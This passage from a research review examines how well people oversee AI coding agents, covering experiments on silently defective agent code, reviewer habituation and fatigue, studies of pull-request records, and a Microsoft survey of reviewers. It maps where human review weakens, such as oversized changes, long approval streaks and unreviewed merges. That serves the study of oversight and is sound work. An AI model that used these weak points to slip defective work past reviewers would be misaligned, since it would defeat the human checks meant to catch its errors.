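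Explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement. In the same study, a comment that only partly described an assertion raised average confidence from 3.99 (with no comment) to 4.25, while accuracy was, if anything, lower. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 people check answers from a web-browsing agent. A new display listed each task's requirements and linked them to the evidence. Accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

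Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative. The average rating was 4.14 for silent defects they resolved and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. Participants also rated themselves more thorough on tasks where they spent more time or ran the code more often than they usually did.

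The ratings were useful only for comparing a person with herself. Someone who generally rated herself highly didn't necessarily check more than someone who gave herself low ratings. The ratings may also seem more accurate than they were because participants gave them at the end, and a person who has just found and fixed a defect has reason to think she was thorough. Still, a reviewer's sense that she has been less careful than usual is probably a better cue to look again than a drop in her confidence.

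Reviewers who feel they have been more thorough may mostly have spent more time. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as AI-written. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. They looked at it for longer, up to 60% longer for a complex passage, but their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length. The researchers take this to mean that they read it no more closely.

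### Time, pauses, eyes and heartbeats

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing and retesting the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. Programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues had nothing to repair, but they still took longer to recognise a wrong assertion than to accept one (123 seconds compared with 97).

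Breast-screening readers also speed up during a session, without clearly finding fewer cancers. Hurrying may harm code review more, because tracing a rule about refunds takes longer than forming an impression of an image. But reviewers may take longer because they have already noticed something odd, in which case slowing everyone down would help less than these figures suggest.

Participants also paused more on tasks where they resolved the defect, spending 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading the requirements or thinking about unusual cases. Cursor movements and typing speed didn't differ between the two kinds of task.

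The more elaborate sensors produced little useful evidence. Data from smart glasses initially suggested that participants fixed their eyes on fewer points per minute when they resolved a defect, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another. The glasses' pulse readings were too noisy to use, and heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. These results are too weak to support an alarm that warns reviewers when their attention has lapsed.

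### The short effect of a visible failure

In interviews before the experiment, one person said that seeing an AI tool cite an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Dissanayake and colleagues wanted to know how long such an effect lasts. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, the programmers resolved 14 of 36, or 39%. (The three groups add up to 27, one short of the total. The paper's significance test fits 13 of 24 better than 12, which would leave the contrast much the same.) Success later fell to 9%. If a failure only made people more alert for a while, success should have risen above 39% and then returned to about that level. A correct result after a failure may reassure people that the problem is over, but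 the 9% comes from 11 tasks done by only six people, who may already have been less able. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty. The 39% isn't a clean baseline either, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

A driving experiment gives some support to the idea that the effect is brief. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) let 40 people watch YouTube in a simulator while the car drove itself. On the last drive, the car twice swerved hard towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Those who experienced this early in the drive watched the road more afterwards, then went back to their videos just as quickly once the car drove normally. Their trust took longer to recover than it had taken to fall, so people may relax their checking while they still feel wary.

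If code reviewers behave like this, the number of uneventful tasks since the last failure may matter more than the number of hours worked. This effect would be habituation or automation complacency, and it could affect someone who is wide awake. A long session with a good agent contains many uneventful tasks in a row. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers of agent code also become more lenient over months, but results from six people can't show that the two changes have the same cause.

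### Why detection rose in the second round

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Fatigue alone would have lowered the rate. Participants went beyond the required checks in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but in the second they chose more relevant checks and understood the results better. When they had evidence of a defect in front of them, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

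Feedback probably explains much of the improvement, though practice with the interface may also have helped in the second round. One participant thought all three first-round solutions were right, learned that one had failed, and concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". Developers seldom find out so quickly what they have missed. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who became less likely to refuse as the session went on, had no earlier miss to learn from.

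The paper gives no count of false alarms, so participants may have become better at recognising faulty code or just more suspicious of all code. The tasks where the agent's code was correct could help separate these explanations, for instance by showing how often participants changed it unnecessarily.

The session may also have been too short to tire anyone. Silent-defect tasks took just under eight minutes on average, so six tasks at that pace would take about 47 minutes, plus time for the practice tasks and fitting the glasses. There were only slight hints of tiredness. Physical arousal fell gradually, which the researchers attributed to people settling in, but detection still rose. Both missing results came from the sixth and last task, during which the system recorded no activity from one participant.

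To learn about long sessions, researchers could extend the same set-up to three or four hours and give feedback to only half the participants. If detection fell only in the group without feedback, learning from mistakes might be offsetting fatigue in the group with it. They would need many more tasks of similar difficulty, because missing many defects like the one in the conflicts task late in the session would be mistaken for fatigue. They would also need older and more experienced programmers, since most of these 36 were young and rated themselves intermediate.

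### Other experiments on checking over time

No other experiment seems to have followed people for hours while counting the defects they missed in agent-written code. In Khojah and colleagues' study, each person reviewed four files in a one-hour session, in an order that varied between participants. The time participants spent looking at the code did not clearly change from the first file to the last. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to score whether participants found them, so people could have found fewer faults in later files even if their reading time stayed the same.

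Kaufman and colleagues limited their participants to ten assertions because people in a small pilot began to lose attention after that many. At the main study's average of about 2.2 minutes per question, ten questions take about 22 minutes. This suggests that a series of similar judgements can become tiresome in well under an hour, although the paper doesn't describe how the researchers recognised the loss of attention.

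In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students an hour to write a program with a tool that suggested one line at a time. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that made a counter go down when it should go up. Students who more often accepted suggestions with a single keystroke also accepted more of the wrong ones (correlation 0.73). The correlation is partly automatic, because someone who accepts every suggestion will accept every wrong one. The researchers recorded the time of each decision but did not analyse how acceptance changed during the hour. Comparing how often students accepted wrong and ordinary suggestions early and late in the hour would show whether they became less discerning or just more willing to accept any suggestion.

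Engagement can also decline within one task. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script. All four paid close attention while planning, but their engagement dropped as the agent filled the screen with text, and they made little effort to check the code at the end. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained. Overload is a more likely cause than hours of work, but four people are too few to establish this.

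*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most closely related to fatigue. Sixty people completed three Python tasks, with different kinds of AI assistance and with none. AI reduced their workload and helped them write more correct code faster, but their stress and fatigue rose from task to task. The researchers attribute part of this rise to the work of checking, which they measured from failures, rewritten code, pauses and other signs. Three tasks are still a short session, and feeling more tired does not necessarily mean missing more defects. But longer pauses were associated with finding defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, so the thinking that makes a review effective may also tire the reviewer.

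## Pull-request records: do reviewers of agent code grow less careful?

The experiments with planted defects usually lasted no more than an hour or two. If people become careless about agents' code over weeks or months, the change is more likely to appear in pull-request records, which cover thousands of ordinary reviews from real projects. However, these records don't show which defects the reviewers overlooked, and researchers who looked in them for a decline in care have reached conflicting conclusions.

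### What AIDev contains

Much of this research uses *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a public collection of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. It covers 116,211 projects and five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The collection ends on 1 August 2025, so its agents were considerably weaker than the ones people use now.

AIDev also includes the reviews for 33,596 of the pull requests, all from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. It records each reviewer's verdict and comments and when she posted them, but not when she started reading, how long she read or what else she had done that day.

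### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* follows individual reviewers through these records from January to July 2025. Haoran Yu and six colleagues selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests and put each person's reviews in order, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The table compares the first tenth of people's reviews with the last tenth.

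| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of people's histories to 13.5 hours in the second half.

The typical reviewer changed less than the table suggests. The totals give more weight to busy reviewers, and 52 people account for more than a fifth of all the reviews. When the researchers compared the first and second halves and counted each person equally, the approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in the second half, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change. An average shift of this size across 400 people is very unlikely to be due to chance.

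It is less clear that the reviewers became more lenient, because the researchers counted reviews, not pull requests. Suppose a reviewer comments on each pull request twice before approving it, so one in three of her reviews is an approval. If the agent improves and needs only one round of comments, her approval rate rises to 50%, even though she approves the same pull requests as before.

The trend developed slowly. The median reviewer contributed 17 reviews, and someone who did 50 over 178 days, the longest span among the busiest reviewers, averaged one every three or four days. Time on task is therefore an unlikely explanation for the trend, because fatigue from one session would not last until a review several days later.

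### Calendar time, size and human-written code

All the main agents received updates during 2025, so approvals could have risen because the code got better. The researchers say they can't rule this out because they had no measure of code quality, but they ran several checks that narrow the possible explanations.

The researchers first checked for an effect of calendar time. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the number of agent reviews the person had already done and the date. They had to leave out 52 people who never approved anything and five who always did. More experience predicted more approval for 65% of reviewers, and a later date did for 46%. This suggests that experience matters more, but the two are hard to separate within one person's history because each new review also happens on a later date. The estimates must also be rough, since the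 median person had only 17 reviews. It would be more convincing to compare different people in the same week, for instance by testing whether reviewers on their thirtieth agent pull request approve more than those on their third.

The researchers also found that the median number of changed lines did not fall, so smaller changes don't explain why reviewers approved more. But size is a poor measure of quality, since a 60-line change can be excellent or badly wrong.

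For the third check, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved human code more often than agent code (37.8% compared with 30.7%). By June, the approval rate for human code had dropped to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agent code, so reviewers had evidently not become more lenient about everything. However, the change could reflect either careless reviewing or better agents, because both would raise approvals for agent code alone. The comparison also uses monthly totals rather than tracking individual reviewers, and only 26 reviewers had enough agent reviews in both periods to be tracked that way.

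In a smaller analysis, people who had reviewed more than one agent became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, rather than any one agent. That is reasonable, but several agents may have improved at once. The pattern was also less even among all repeat reviewers. Their approval of Copilot's code rose by 9.1 points, while the changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were small enough to be due to chance.

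### Earned trust, workload or habituation

The researchers offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code is usually sound, and so sensibly demand stronger evidence before objecting. A growing backlog may push them towards approving. Or they may have become habituated.

They favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before.

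The number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss, so better code should also get fewer comments. Approvals also probably come with fewer comments than other reviews do. Suppose approvals never include comments and other reviews average 1.40. The overall average would then fall from 1.01 comments per review with 27.9% approvals to 0.81 with 42.4%, close to the 0.79 that the researchers found. This is an extreme case, since real approvals do sometimes include comments, but much of the decline could follow from the rise in approvals alone. If so, the decline would add little evidence beyond that rise.

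Another difficulty with habituation is that it should develop after many uneventful reviews, and these reviewers didn't have many. Even in the last tenth, more than half of their reviews ended without an approval, so they were often reminded that agents' code needed attention. Anthropic's testers, who saw dozens of harmless prompts in a row, had much more opportunity to become habituated.

The longer wait is consistent with a growing backlog, but it includes nights, weekends and any time before the reviewer noticed the request. The researchers conclude that changes waited longer in the queue and that people spent less time inspecting them. They measured only the total wait, so the claim about inspection time is a guess.

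The cause seems to matter in practice, although they also argue that it doesn't because agent code gets less scrutiny either way. If the agents improved enough, reviewers could approve more changes while letting fewer defects through, whereas habituation would lead them to miss more of the defective changes, so a team should respond to the two situations in opposite ways.

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined the wording of 10,104 inline comments by the same 400 reviewers. They again found that approvals rose, but this is not new evidence because the reviews are the same. They expected comments to become vaguer as reviewers gained experience, but found no clear decline on any of four measures. Code names, file paths and line references were as dense in the last tenth of reviews as in the first. The share of comments that suggested an action, asked a question or included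 code fell from 73.3% to 70.7%, which could be chance. Comments stayed about 17 or 18 words long.

Reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments, but not worse ones. This is weak evidence against their having begun to skim everything. It can't rule out that they approved some changes unread, because those reviews would leave no comments to analyse.

Individual reviewers did change how they wrote. The researchers used a language model to convert each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A reviewer's later comments differed from the earlier ones more than when the researchers shuffled the order of the comments. But reviewers changed in different directions, and they may simply have moved to another part of the project. A program that used these numbers to predict whether a group of comments came from the first or second half of a reviewer's history was right 66% of the time,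 compared with 55% for always guessing "second half". Yu and colleagues suggest using such a measure to monitor habituation, but the same change could appear when a reviewer becomes careless or starts commenting on a different subject.

### The same trend in projects without agents

Judging whether agents caused a rise in approvals requires a comparison with people who had no contact with them. Awan (2026), which also uses AIDev, followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, along with 228 developers from projects where no agents were active. The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. If approvals rose by 10 points where agents arrived and by 9 points elsewhere, the estimated effect of the agents would be 1 point, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

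After projects began using agents, developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in projects without agents, so Awan attributes this to broader changes in software development. The only large change that seemed connected with agents was that pull-request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Developers also tested slightly more, which would be surprising if they had stopped caring.

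The study's question differs somewhat from the one in *Habituation at the Gate*. Developers can't review agents' code before agents arrive, so a before-and-after comparison shows how agents affect someone's reviewing in general. A developer could become careless about agents' changes but remain strict about her colleagues'. The comparison projects may also have contained AI-written code that people submitted under their own names. Subtracting those projects' trend would then remove part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

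Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar decline in more recent data. They compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to June 2026 in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the others. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use, as they had before. By the end, 17% of pull requests had traces of AI use. The researchers describe this figure as a minimum, so the second group probably contained plenty of AI-written code too.

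This drop looks less like carelessness given how much more code there was. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate per thousand lines would have fallen to 35% of its earlier level. The match with the observed drop is only rough, because the median contributor's increase isn't the increase in total code. Still, reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, but on far more code.

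Data from the company that He and colleagues studied show this more directly. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. As a result, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Over the same period, the share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

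That is the result to expect from overload, which should affect all code in the queue, whoever wrote it, while habituation to agents should affect mainly agent code. At this company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

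### More reviews of agent code, but often by the person who ran the agent

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. The Carnegie Mellon University group collected the full pull-request histories of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human pull requests.

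People who had been merging agents' work unchecked may have learned to check it. But the mix of projects may also have changed. If hobbyists used agents first and projects with strict review rules followed, the share of unreviewed pull requests would fall even if no project changed its habits. A recorded review can also be a single click. About half of the agent pull requests (50.2%) received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones.

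The researchers also looked at who did the reviewing. The table averages the results across projects for the whole period, counting each project equally, so the share without review is higher than the most recent figure.

| Who reviewed the merged pull request | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only its author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
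| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether the second row counts as independent review. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer. The last three rows then add up to 65.5% of agent pull requests with an independent review, compared with 48.0% of human ones. If the agent is a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the figure for agent pull requests drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible.

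The second definition is more useful for questions about fatigue, because the person who ran the agent may be reviewing at the end of a long session. In 74.6% of cases, that person was the only reviewer or nobody reviewed the change.

### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out what each study compared.

| Study | What it compared | Main change in review |
|---|---|---|
| *Habituation at the Gate* | The same reviewers' earlier and later reviews of agent code | More approvals, fewer comments |
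| Awan | Developers before and after agents arrived, and developers in projects without agents | More permissive in both groups |
| Bodkin and colleagues | AI projects in early 2024 and up to June 2026 | Fewer comments per line, with or without traceable AI use |
| He and colleagues | One company before and after a push to use AI | Less human review, more silent approvals |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agent and human pull requests in the same projects | Fewer agent changes merged without review |

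Some of these results only appear to conflict, because they concern different parts of the process. A project can start to review nearly every agent pull request but give each one less attention, which would be consistent with both *Habituation at the Gate* and Agarwal and colleagues. The studies also cover different periods. *Habituation at the Gate* ends in July 2025, when, according to Agarwal and colleagues, many projects were still merging agents' code without looking at it.

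Results also depend on how researchers select and weight the data. Bodkin and colleagues found that pull requests with traceable AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when they gave each contributor equal weight. Agarwal and colleagues note that studies of AIDev have reached opposite conclusions even about whether agents' changes are larger than people's, depending on which agents and projects the studies include.

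The findings on human code are harder to reconcile. Awan found that reviews became more permissive in projects without agents, while *Habituation at the Gate* found that approval of human code fell. In their follow-up, Yu and colleagues describe those same approvals as having no clear direction. Until we know how reviewers' treatment of human code changed in 2025, it is hard to judge how unusual their treatment of agent code was.

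### Missed defects, hours worked and time of day

None of the five studies reports how many defects reviewers missed. None relates how carefully people reviewed to the time of day or the hours they had already worked, so the studies can't show whether long or late sessions affect review. They also don't show how strained reviewers felt, which Microsoft asked about in a 2026 survey.

He and colleagues come closest, because they recorded both late work and what happened after merging. Besides counting reversals, they checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon afterwards. In the two weeks after such a change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature there. This test is coarse, since the researchers couldn't see whether the fix concerned the same files. They also didn't compare reviews from different hours, though they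 could use the same records to test whether a reviewer approves without comment more often in the evening than in the morning.

An analyst could use AIDev's timestamps to reconstruct runs of reviews, as researchers did with breast-screening readers, but with more gaps. The data leave out most of a reviewer's other work, and user records don't include a time zone, so the analyst would have to guess whether a reviewer posted at noon or at midnight.

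Yu and colleagues say that defect rates after merging would be the cleanest test of habituation. AIDev doesn't include them, but researchers can add such information to allow a better test. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), for example, followed AIDev pull requests for 90 days after merging and compared 9,750 from agents with 4,027 from people in the same 810 projects.

With data like these, one could compare the changes that experienced reviewers approved with those that newcomers approved, using changes by the same agent from the same weeks. If the changes approved by experienced reviewers later needed more repairs, that would point to habituation. If they needed no more repairs despite a higher approval rate, the reviewers' trust was probably justified. The comparison would have to account for the possibility that experienced reviewers get harder changes, and it would miss defects that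 nobody discovers within 90 days.

### Proposals to rotate reviewers and audit approvals

*Habituation at the Gate* ends with three proposals. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' pull requests. They could audit streaks by inspecting changes again when the reviewer has approved many in a row. They could also show reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside data on defects found later. The researchers did not test any of these proposals.

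An audit triggered by a long streak of approvals would need a different limit for each agent. If a careful reviewer approves 42% of an agent's changes, the chance that any given ten are all approved is about 1 in 6,000, so a streak of ten is worth checking. If she approves 95% because the agent is better, the chance that any given 20 are all approved is about 36%, so the audit would keep flagging careful reviewers. Auditing randomly chosen changes would avoid this and would also show how many defects the reviewer had missed.

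Reviewers would learn what they had overlooked only under the third proposal. Such feedback probably helped the laboratory participants find more defects in their second round. But the proposal depends on somebody discovering the defects and tracing them back to the review.

Rotation requires at least two people who can review the code, but many small teams seem to rely on one. The researcher Raida found that in small projects with more than 30 agent pull requests, most of those pull requests still went through a single reviewer, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026).

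## Microsoft's 2026 survey of code reviewers

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at a large software company with wide access to AI whether they felt tired when reviewing code or wished they had looked more carefully, which pull-request records can't show. The paper doesn't name the company, but it is almost certainly Microsoft, because three of the four authors work there, the fourth did the research as an intern there, and they mention "our company's internal ethics review".

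Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in the conclusion that AI could strengthen human review. The findings about strain are less favorable to the company.

### Who answered

The researchers began by interviewing 24 developers for 50 minutes each. They recruited 17 of these developers from two very large code collections, starting with the people who had commented on the most pull requests in the previous six weeks. The interviews therefore mostly describe reviewers with unusually heavy review loads.

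The survey reached more typical reviewers. Between 29 July and 21 August 2026, the researchers emailed 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on code. They received 2,590 usable responses (9%), and 1,806 people (6%) finished the survey. The median respondent had ten years' experience and reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week. Anyone who had approved changes for six weeks without writing a comment was ineligible, so the survey left out some of the people most likely to approve code without reading it.

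Most questions have far fewer than 2,590 answers. To keep the survey short, the researchers gave about 40% of respondents questions about the difficulties of review and the rest questions about using AI to review. Only people who had worked before AI-assisted coding could compare the two periods. All of them compared how hard it was to keep up, giving 825 answers, but each then saw only two of the four other sets of comparisons. The results on mental fatigue come from 322 people.

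If those 322 respondents were a random sample of reviewers, a result of 56% would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The low response rate is a bigger problem. If reviewers who felt drained were twice as likely to answer as the others, a result of 56% would mean that 39% of all reviewers felt drained. If they were half as likely to answer, perhaps because they were too tired, the true figure would be 72%.

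### More drained and less thorough

The table shows how respondents compared their current reviewing with their reviewing before AI-assisted coding. The remaining respondents reported no change or neither agreed nor disagreed.

| Change since AI-assisted coding | Agreed, or more often | Disagreed, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| Review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
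| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The code looked right but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 20% | 47% |

In a separate question about how often these problems occurred, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 47% said that changes were too large at least half the time.

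Respondents also said that descriptions had improved and that they saw ignored comments and repeated mistakes less often. These positive answers make it harder to dismiss the ones about strain as a general dislike of AI.

The question about patience and focus is difficult to interpret because losing one may affect review differently from losing the other. A reviewer who loses focus may become worse at recognising defects, which would lower her sensitivity, while one who loses patience may recognise them as well as ever in the code she reads but read less of it. One interviewee, asked to stay in full control of the code, said that "a switch flipped" and he no longer had the patience to read line by line, which sounds more like a loss of willingness than of ability.

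### From more code to shallower reviews

Newman and colleagues propose a path from AI-assisted coding to poor review. Authors produce more and larger pull requests, and both managers and authors want them approved quickly. Some authors haven't read their own code, so reviewers have to work out what it does and why it is there. The extra work tires them, and they review less thoroughly or miss some changes altogether.

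Of the survey respondents who had reviewed code before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up than before and 22% found it easier. In interviews, one reviewer described asking why the code did something and being told that the AI had done it and the author had left it like that. Another used to review a trusted colleague's work less strictly, but now reviews every change as strictly as she would an intern's, because she can't tell how much of it the colleague has checked.

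The evidence connecting the steps comes mainly from interviews. The researchers don't report whether the respondents who saw the largest changes were also the most drained, or whether the most drained were the least thorough. The survey also provides little evidence that more changes now escape review. Nineteen per cent of respondents said it had become more common for people to merge changes before they could review them, and 14% said it had become less common. This difference could be due to chance.

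One interviewee described an agent that fixed a problem in an email product, but its fix would have broken the way everyone viewed their mail about 99% of the time. The team noticed only after the code had been checked in. The account doesn't establish whether the reviewer was tired, rushed or unfamiliar with that part of the program.

A reviewer may also read less closely on purpose. Seventy-one per cent said their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, and some interviewees trusted AI to find the smaller mistakes. That may be a sensible division of labour, but the silent defects in the gym software experiment were small mistakes, such as ignoring a refund. A reviewer who concentrates on the design could miss one even when fully rested.

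### AI reviewers and the workload

In the survey, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code, most of them at least half the time. Among those asked, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% that it had made them worse, while 68% said that it had made them faster and 11% slower.

People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not. The researchers tested four measures of AI use and exposure, and none was associated with less difficulty.

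The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. AI may have helped him a great deal and still left him busier than a colleague who never needed it. A comparison at one point in time can't distinguish this case from one in which AI doesn't help. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so there is hardly anyone to form a comparison group.

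AI review also creates work. In 28% of answers, people said its comments were hard or slow to verify at least half the time. Nearly half (46%) worried at least half the time that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves after relying on it. Both problems could cancel some of the time saved, and the second suggests that reviewers don't always trust a faster review.

### What reviewers found most helpful

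The researchers asked which measures, apart from AI review tools, had helped most. Respondents could name two that they had used or seen in use. This favored measures that many people had tried, so the last column of the table divides each measure's votes by the number of people who knew it.

| Measure | Had used or seen it | Named it in their top two | Approximate share of those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
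| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Changes must be ready before review | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Block changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Assign more people or hours | 31% | 11% | 35% |
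| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% | 14% |

Self-review received the most votes. Training did best among people familiar with it, but few were, and some of them may have had hardly any other measures to choose from. Meetings about review culture did badly both in total votes and among people familiar with them.

In a separate ranking of 14 ways to use AI review, the favourite was having authors run it on their own changes before asking a person to look. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a 29% chance that someone would rank this first, compared with 7% if all 14 were equally popular. A third ranking covered eight ways for reviewers to manage their attention. Concentrating on selected parts of a change tied for first with setting aside more time, but all eight were so close that their order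 means little.

The researchers point out that a measure people find helpful may not have improved their reviews. For example, if the author removes the obvious mistakes in a self-review, the reviewer has less to correct and will probably be grateful. But the remaining defects will be rarer and harder to see, and people tend to object less readily when faults are rare. The reviewer would feel the same relief if she had become less critical. Self-review also shifts work to the author, who may be at the end of a long agent session.

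None of the 36 options in the three rankings involved taking breaks, limiting session length or avoiding review at night. The rankings therefore can't show how useful rest would be compared with smaller changes or better explanations.

### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide evidence that human work limits how much AI-written code reaches users. They combined GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

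Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, wrote an estimated 17.3 times as many lines of code. They opened 2.5 times as many pull requests but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users install. If all the extra code went into pull requests, each would contain about seven times as many lines as before. That would help explain why 60% of the reviewers in the Microsoft survey came across oversized changes more often.

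The researchers explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, the output of one stage is

(½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code that arrives and H is the human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code without adding effort raises output by 21%. No amount of additional code can raise it by more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights would produce a ceiling.

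Review would fit this pattern as a human bottleneck, but so would deciding what to build, testing it and choosing when to release it. A team that publishes once a month may put more into each release. Much of the extra code may also not be worth releasing, which the researchers can't rule out because they could judge quality only indirectly. Total use of new apps in four large marketplaces didn't grow either, but reviewers don't control that.

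The bottleneck is better evidence that there is too much code to review than that people review it badly. If reviewers had started approving everything on sight, review would hold up very little code. The bottleneck suggests that at least some of them still take time over it or leave it waiting, so the gap also doesn't show that reviewers have become careless.

### "Brain fry" in other jobs

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, studied AI-related mental strain across a wider range of jobs. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers. They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. The figure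 was 18% in software engineering and development, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

This figure is much lower than the 56% at Microsoft, but the questions were different. Someone can find code review more draining than it used to be without reaching the limit of her capacity. The definition of brain fry also includes its cause, so a worker who answers yes has already attributed it to AI, and her answer isn't independent evidence that AI caused it.

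The workers most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents. According to BCG's own summary of *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, the amount of AI a person uses matters less than how she and her employer organise its use. BCG, a consultancy, advises companies on such questions, so this conclusion suits its business. Still, the finding about several agents is what one would expect from overload.

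Workers with brain fry also made 11% more minor errors and 39% more major errors, according to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business*. These figures come from a survey, so they probably reflect the mistakes workers remembered and were willing to report. People who feel exhausted may remember more of their mistakes, and making mistakes can be exhausting.

### Why overload fits better than long sessions

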